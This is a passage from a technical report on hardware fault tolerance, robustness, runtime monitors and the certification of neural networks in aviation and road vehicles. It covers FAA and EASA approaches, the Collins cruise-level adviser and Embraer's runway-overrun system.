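Masked faults go unnoticed, so they can accumulate in a network that seems to work perfectly. In experiments by Geissler and colleagues, flipping one sign or exponent bit in a weight caused errors on roughly 7 to 10% of images, while ten flips caused errors on at least half.

Error-correcting memory can hide faults too. It corrects a flipped bit whenever the processor reads the word, but unless it also writes the correction back, the stored bit stays wrong. A second flip in the same word then exceeds what it can correct. With N words of 72 bits, r upsets per bit per hour and a reload every T hours, this happens at an average hourly rate of about

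N × (72r)² × T / 2

The network in the budget needs 1.25 million such words. At 40,000 feet, separate strikes would cause 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ double errors per hour with yearly reloading and 2 × 10⁻¹² with reloading every ten hours. Reloading more often would gain little, because most double errors would then come from single strikes that flip two bits in one word. If one upset in 10,000 does this, the rate is 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 30,000 times the rate from separate strikes with ten-hour reloading. If 99.9% of these double errors were harmless, the rate of harmful ones would still be well below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Correction and regular reloading can therefore bring the weight memory within the limit, but they don't protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

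Redundant computers have the same problem. Suppose three computers vote and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If a mechanic finds and repairs failures after every ten-hour flight, two computers will be faulty at once about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If failures go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the rate is a hundred times higher. The first failure doesn't change the voted output, so the voting system has to report every disagreement, even when the majority is still correct. A device can check its stored weights by regularly comparing a checksum of the whole memory with a recorded value, which also reveals flips that have not yet affected an answer.

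### Why tolerance says little about the undamaged network

All these defences aim to make a damaged network behave like the intact one, so they don't correct errors the intact network makes. Suppose a car meets one pedestrian an hour and its intact network misses one in 10,000. It then misses 10⁻⁴ pedestrians per hour, about 160 times the budget's rate of harmful upsets in flight. Eliminating every hardware fault would reduce the combined rate by less than 1%. Fault-free memory would not have helped the runway network in the second section either, because training had not prepared it for the wing's shadow.

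Neither tolerance of damage nor input robustness implies the other. Suppose a score is one weight times one input and has to stay above 0.5. With a weight of 0.01 and an input of 100, the score is 1. Changing the input by 1 moves the score by only 0.01, but reducing the weight by 0.01 brings the score to zero. With a weight of 100 and an input of 0.01, the score is again 1, but now reducing the input by 0.01 brings it to zero, while the same change to the weight moves it by only 0.0001.

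Making a network more robust to changes in its inputs can make it less robust to changes in its weights. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to read handwritten digits, then made small changes to the images and weights in the most harmful direction they could find. Adversarial training, which uses altered images, made a network less robust to weight changes than ordinary training did. Training against weight changes improved input robustness only slightly. Combining adversarial training with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes raised an overall score for robustness to both kinds of change by about 24% over adversarial training alone.

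*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* reports a similar conflict for a different type of network and a different kind of damage. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 98% of normal digits and 91% of strongly altered ones. As the researchers set more randomly chosen weights to zero, it began to fail earlier than an ordinary network, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the weights were gone. After losing 40%, it averaged 70% accuracy on normal digits, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over five runs. The results support the direction of the effect but vary too much to give a precise size.

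*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compared many versions of adversarial training and found that the networks most robust to altered inputs also tended to be less sensitive to changes in their weights. A plausible reason is that each layer adds up products of weights and inputs, so a small change to the weights can have the same effect on those sums as a small change to the input. Training on altered inputs would therefore also prepare the network for some altered weights. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) develops a theory of this kind.

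These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2021 comparison was among adversarially trained networks, whereas the digit experiments compared such networks with ordinary ones. The size of the weight changes also matters. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight changes during training improved input robustness, while large ones reduced it, perhaps because coping with them took up too much of the network's capacity. An assessor therefore needs to test input robustness and tolerance of weight damage separately.

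### Copies and diverse networks

When three copies of a network run on separate computers, a majority vote can override a hardware fault in one of them. If each copy independently suffers 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ harmful upsets per hour, and the system repairs each upset within the hour, two copies will be wrong together only about 10⁻¹² times per hour. But all three copies have the same weights, so if one intact copy misses a pedestrian, the others will too. Voting therefore leaves the rate of missed pedestrians at 10⁻⁴ per hour. It also fails if all three copies are loaded from the same corrupted file.

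Developers can instead train different networks on different data, but this doesn't make their mistakes independent. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Now suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of scenes, where each network independently misses one pedestrian in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often.

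Knight and Leveson's 27 hand-written programs, described in the third section, shared failures in this way. Wan and Wang's tests of vision-language models suggest that learned systems do too, since the combinations of disturbances that had made other models fail best predicted where the next one would fail. An assessor should therefore measure how often diverse networks fail on the same difficult inputs instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

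### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor watches a network in operation and warns when its output may be wrong. Unlike the hardware defences, it can catch mistakes made by an undamaged network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that warns when the pattern of active units differs too much from those seen in training. On a network that reads traffic signs, the monitor warned on 4.58% of images, and the network was wrong on about 55% of those. If a camera took ten varied images a second, the monitor would give a false warning roughly every five seconds, which is too often for its warnings to be used to trigger an emergency stop.

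A monitor of this kind looks for unfamiliar inputs, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by whether they catch the network's errors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) also measures the danger that remains with the monitor in place and how much the monitor interferes with the system's task. Without this last measure, a monitor that rejected every input would rank best. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives such a monitor as an extreme case of safety with bad performance.

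*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a monitor called FAME. In 100 difficult scenarios, a network silently broke its safety requirement 31 times, and FAME caught 29 of these. It gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. These samples are small, so at 95% confidence, FAME could be missing up to 19% of such failures and raising false alarms in up to 3% of normal scenarios. Its developers traced the two misses to a gap in the specification, so a second monitor built to the same specification would probably have missed them too.

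A monitor with its own sensor avoids some shared causes of failure. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes systems that compare a camera network's output with measurements from a second camera or from lidar, which finds distances with laser light. Low sun could blind both cameras, while lidar supplies its own light. But heavy fog can impair lidar and cameras together, so even different kinds of sensors need to be tested together.

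When a monitor gives a warning, a backup has to take control, such as a simple program that brakes or holds a steady course. Engineers can analyse such a program more thoroughly than a network, and may even be able to argue, as in the third section, that it probably contains no faults. The backup also takes over when the network crashes and gives no answer, as happened in the beam tests.

The warning has to come while the backup can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor takes a second to react, the car covers another 20 metres first, so the monitor has to detect an obstacle the network missed from at least 60 metres away. An aircraft about to land can't simply stop, so it needs a different backup. Testing the monitor and the backup separately would not reveal a warning that comes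 too late.

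## What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation authorities have begun to accept neural networks for functions where a wrong answer does limited harm. The evidence is mainly test results and records of how the developer collected data and trained the network. EASA does not yet accept applications for assurance levels A and B, the two most stringent.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest American example is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. The conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The function was not new, and a Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) says that "the goal was to test the certification path itself".

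The network is at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe what the company submitted. The company explained the network's design, purpose and operational design domain. It described where the training data came from, how engineers selected the data, and which tools and settings they used for training. It also supplied test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

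After more than a year of work, Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, meaning the evidence that will show that a product meets the existing rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that its general guidance doesn't cover. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, but it does not itself give permission to install the function in an aircraft.

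The agreement sets no precedent for critical functions, partly because it covers only one function. Level D also avoids the hardest problem with networks, which is tracing the weights to detailed requirements. As the first section explained, DO-178C doesn't call for those requirements at that level. Because the network replaces an algorithm, engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test, which they can't do for a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images.

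The amount of testing needed differs even more. By the calculation in the third section, about 3,000 failure-free hours can support the limit at level D, but level A would need three billion. A pilot can also ignore a poor suggestion about altitude, but may have no time to correct a mistake by a network that controls the aircraft near the ground.

### Judging the model or the way it was made

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing methods wherever they work and starts with less critical functions so that the FAA and manufacturers can gain experience at low risk. It also limits the first approvals to networks that stop learning before they enter service.

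In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn them into requirements and show that the installed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the development data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
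- **Confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the model's calculation is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the development data cover all valid inputs.

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, extends development assurance to the data and the training. Applicants have to show that their data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of real use. They must keep records that link each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. They must also test the model on independent data and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer does not make it perform worse. Engineers and pilots must get suitable explanations of the model's outputs.

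One objective requires a numerical bound on generalisation. The simplest bounds in the third section are useless for large networks, so applicants will probably have to rely on tests with data not used in training.

EASA examines the development process because, as it told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it" (EASA, 2026). Authorities already use this reasoning for complex software. The FAA is concerned that a standard about development may put too little emphasis on the product that flies.

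Examples from earlier sections support both sides. Reviewing the training data for the runway network in the second section would have revealed, before any testing, that all the images came from the same time of day. But training records would not have shown which single weight could ruin Llama-7B.

The two approaches overlap more than their descriptions suggest. The FAA received details of Collins's training data and procedure, and EASA requires tests of the finished model. EASA even prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software. If they claim credit for it, they have to qualify it, which means showing that it is trustworthy.

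Neither authority relaxes the requirements just because a network is a small part of a larger system. Pairing a network with a monitor, as in the designs in the previous section, therefore does not automatically lower the network's assurance level.

The main problem the disagreement creates for manufacturers is duplicated work. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that preparing separate evidence for each authority could make some products too expensive to develop. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, wants regulators to recognise one another's safety findings. It also argues that regulators who move too quickly could create rules that are impossible to reconcile later.

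### Rules that are still drafts

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). These levels describe how much the system does by itself and are separate from assurance levels A to E. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

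In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which is guidance and not law, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human user may be far away or not involved during the operation.

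Until the rules are final, EASA uses its concept papers to write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular project. So in practice EASA also works case by case, but it starts from a common list of objectives.

The two authorities may eventually share a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, has worked on machine learning since 2019, and both authorities take part. The target date for the standard has slipped. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked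 examples and other supporting reports should follow in mid-2027.

The 2025 draft of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed. It stops at level C, so applicants can't use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. The committee had not agreed on what to require at those levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, also describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems for tasks such as flight control and collision avoidance.

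The draft treats memory, graphics processors and other supporting components as ordinary hardware that can fail at random. Engineers therefore assess damage to stored weights separately from mistakes in training. The first edition does not cover information security, including attacks that flip chosen bits. A separate group within the committee is studying security.

Random damage is also less of an obstacle at the levels now open to networks. The image classifier that Agiakatsikas and colleagues tested in a neutron beam would output a wrong class about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour at 40,000 feet. This rate is about half the limit for a level C function and less than a hundredth of the limit for level D, but 54 times the limit for level B.

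### The first approvals

In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, announced a special condition for neural networks in an Embraer system that warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, the same basic type as the ACAS Xu networks, and their weights are fixed. According to ANAC, Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly and accurately with little memory. The system only gives warnings and can't move the aircraft's controls.

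EASA approved Embraer's runway-overrun system for its E2 airliners in July 2026, after ANAC had certified it. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that the system continuously checks whether enough distance remains, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability, and the state of the runway. If not, the crew can abandon the landing or, after touchdown, brake differently.

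That article doesn't mention neural networks, and AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers only to "predictive algorithms". But the manufacturer, the function and the order of approvals match ANAC's announcement. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had also named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first use of AI under EASA's new approach. So the system is very probably a neural network approved for European airliners, and perhaps the first.

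The approval is a bigger step than the Collins agreement because airlines can now use the system. But it doesn't show what evidence would be enough for a more critical function. ANAC's announcement gives neither the assurance level nor any test results. The network also has the advantages that made ACAS Xu manageable: its inputs are mostly measured quantities, and engineers can calculate stopping distances by other means.

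A camera system would be a harder test. Daedalean, which worked with EASA on the generalisation study in the third section, has developed networks that detect other aircraft in camera images, and it applied for level C. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. EASA's AI programme manager later suggested early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No approval seems to have followed yet.

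### Formal proof and fault injection in the rules

Neither American nor European aviation rules require a formal proof about a neural network. An applicant may offer one to the FAA, for instance to show that a small network's outputs are not too sensitive to its inputs. EASA is studying formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic test generation as ways to meet its objectives. For ordinary software, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets formal analysis replace some tests.

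A developer who used a proof in place of tests would normally have to qualify the verifier or check its output independently. The bugs described in the fifth section show why this matters. A proof certificate with a simple checker would make the output easier to check.

Fault injection is also optional. Aviation rules require applicants to assess hardware failures and meet the probability limits, but largely let them choose the method. An applicant who claims that most bit flips are harmless will probably need fault injection results as evidence.

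| Rules or guidance | Formal proof | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|
| FAA issue papers | Allowed, if the FAA agrees | Allowed, as support for the hardware assessment |
| EASA guidance | Allowed, and under study as an accepted method | Allowed, as support for the hardware assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Recommended for high-risk systems | Recommended, more strongly at the stricter levels |
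| IEC 61511, for process plants | No provision for neural networks | No provision for neural networks |

Standards for road vehicles are more specific. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles and works alongside the more general ISO 26262. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that ISO/PAS 8800 and two related documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. ISO 26262 recommends injecting faults, but it allows developers to replace a recommended method with another if they justify the choice.

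These standards are not laws, however. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so a regulator does not normally review such evidence before a car goes on sale. Compliance with a detailed recommendation for cars may therefore get less outside scrutiny than compliance with a brief agreement with the FAA.

IEC 61511 covers the systems that shut down a chemical plant or similar installation when, for example, a temperature gets too high. Fink and colleagues point out that the standard does not consider neural networks for this purpose. A plant can still use a network for everyday control and rely on a conventional system for emergency shutdown.

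CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring networks for everyday control, including one that runs a cooling tower. Its engineers follow a procedure from the newer AI standards. A safety engineer sets the overall requirement, a control engineer turns it into limits on quantities such as temperature, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits in a form that a verifier can check. They often have to repeat these steps before the formal version matches what they meant.
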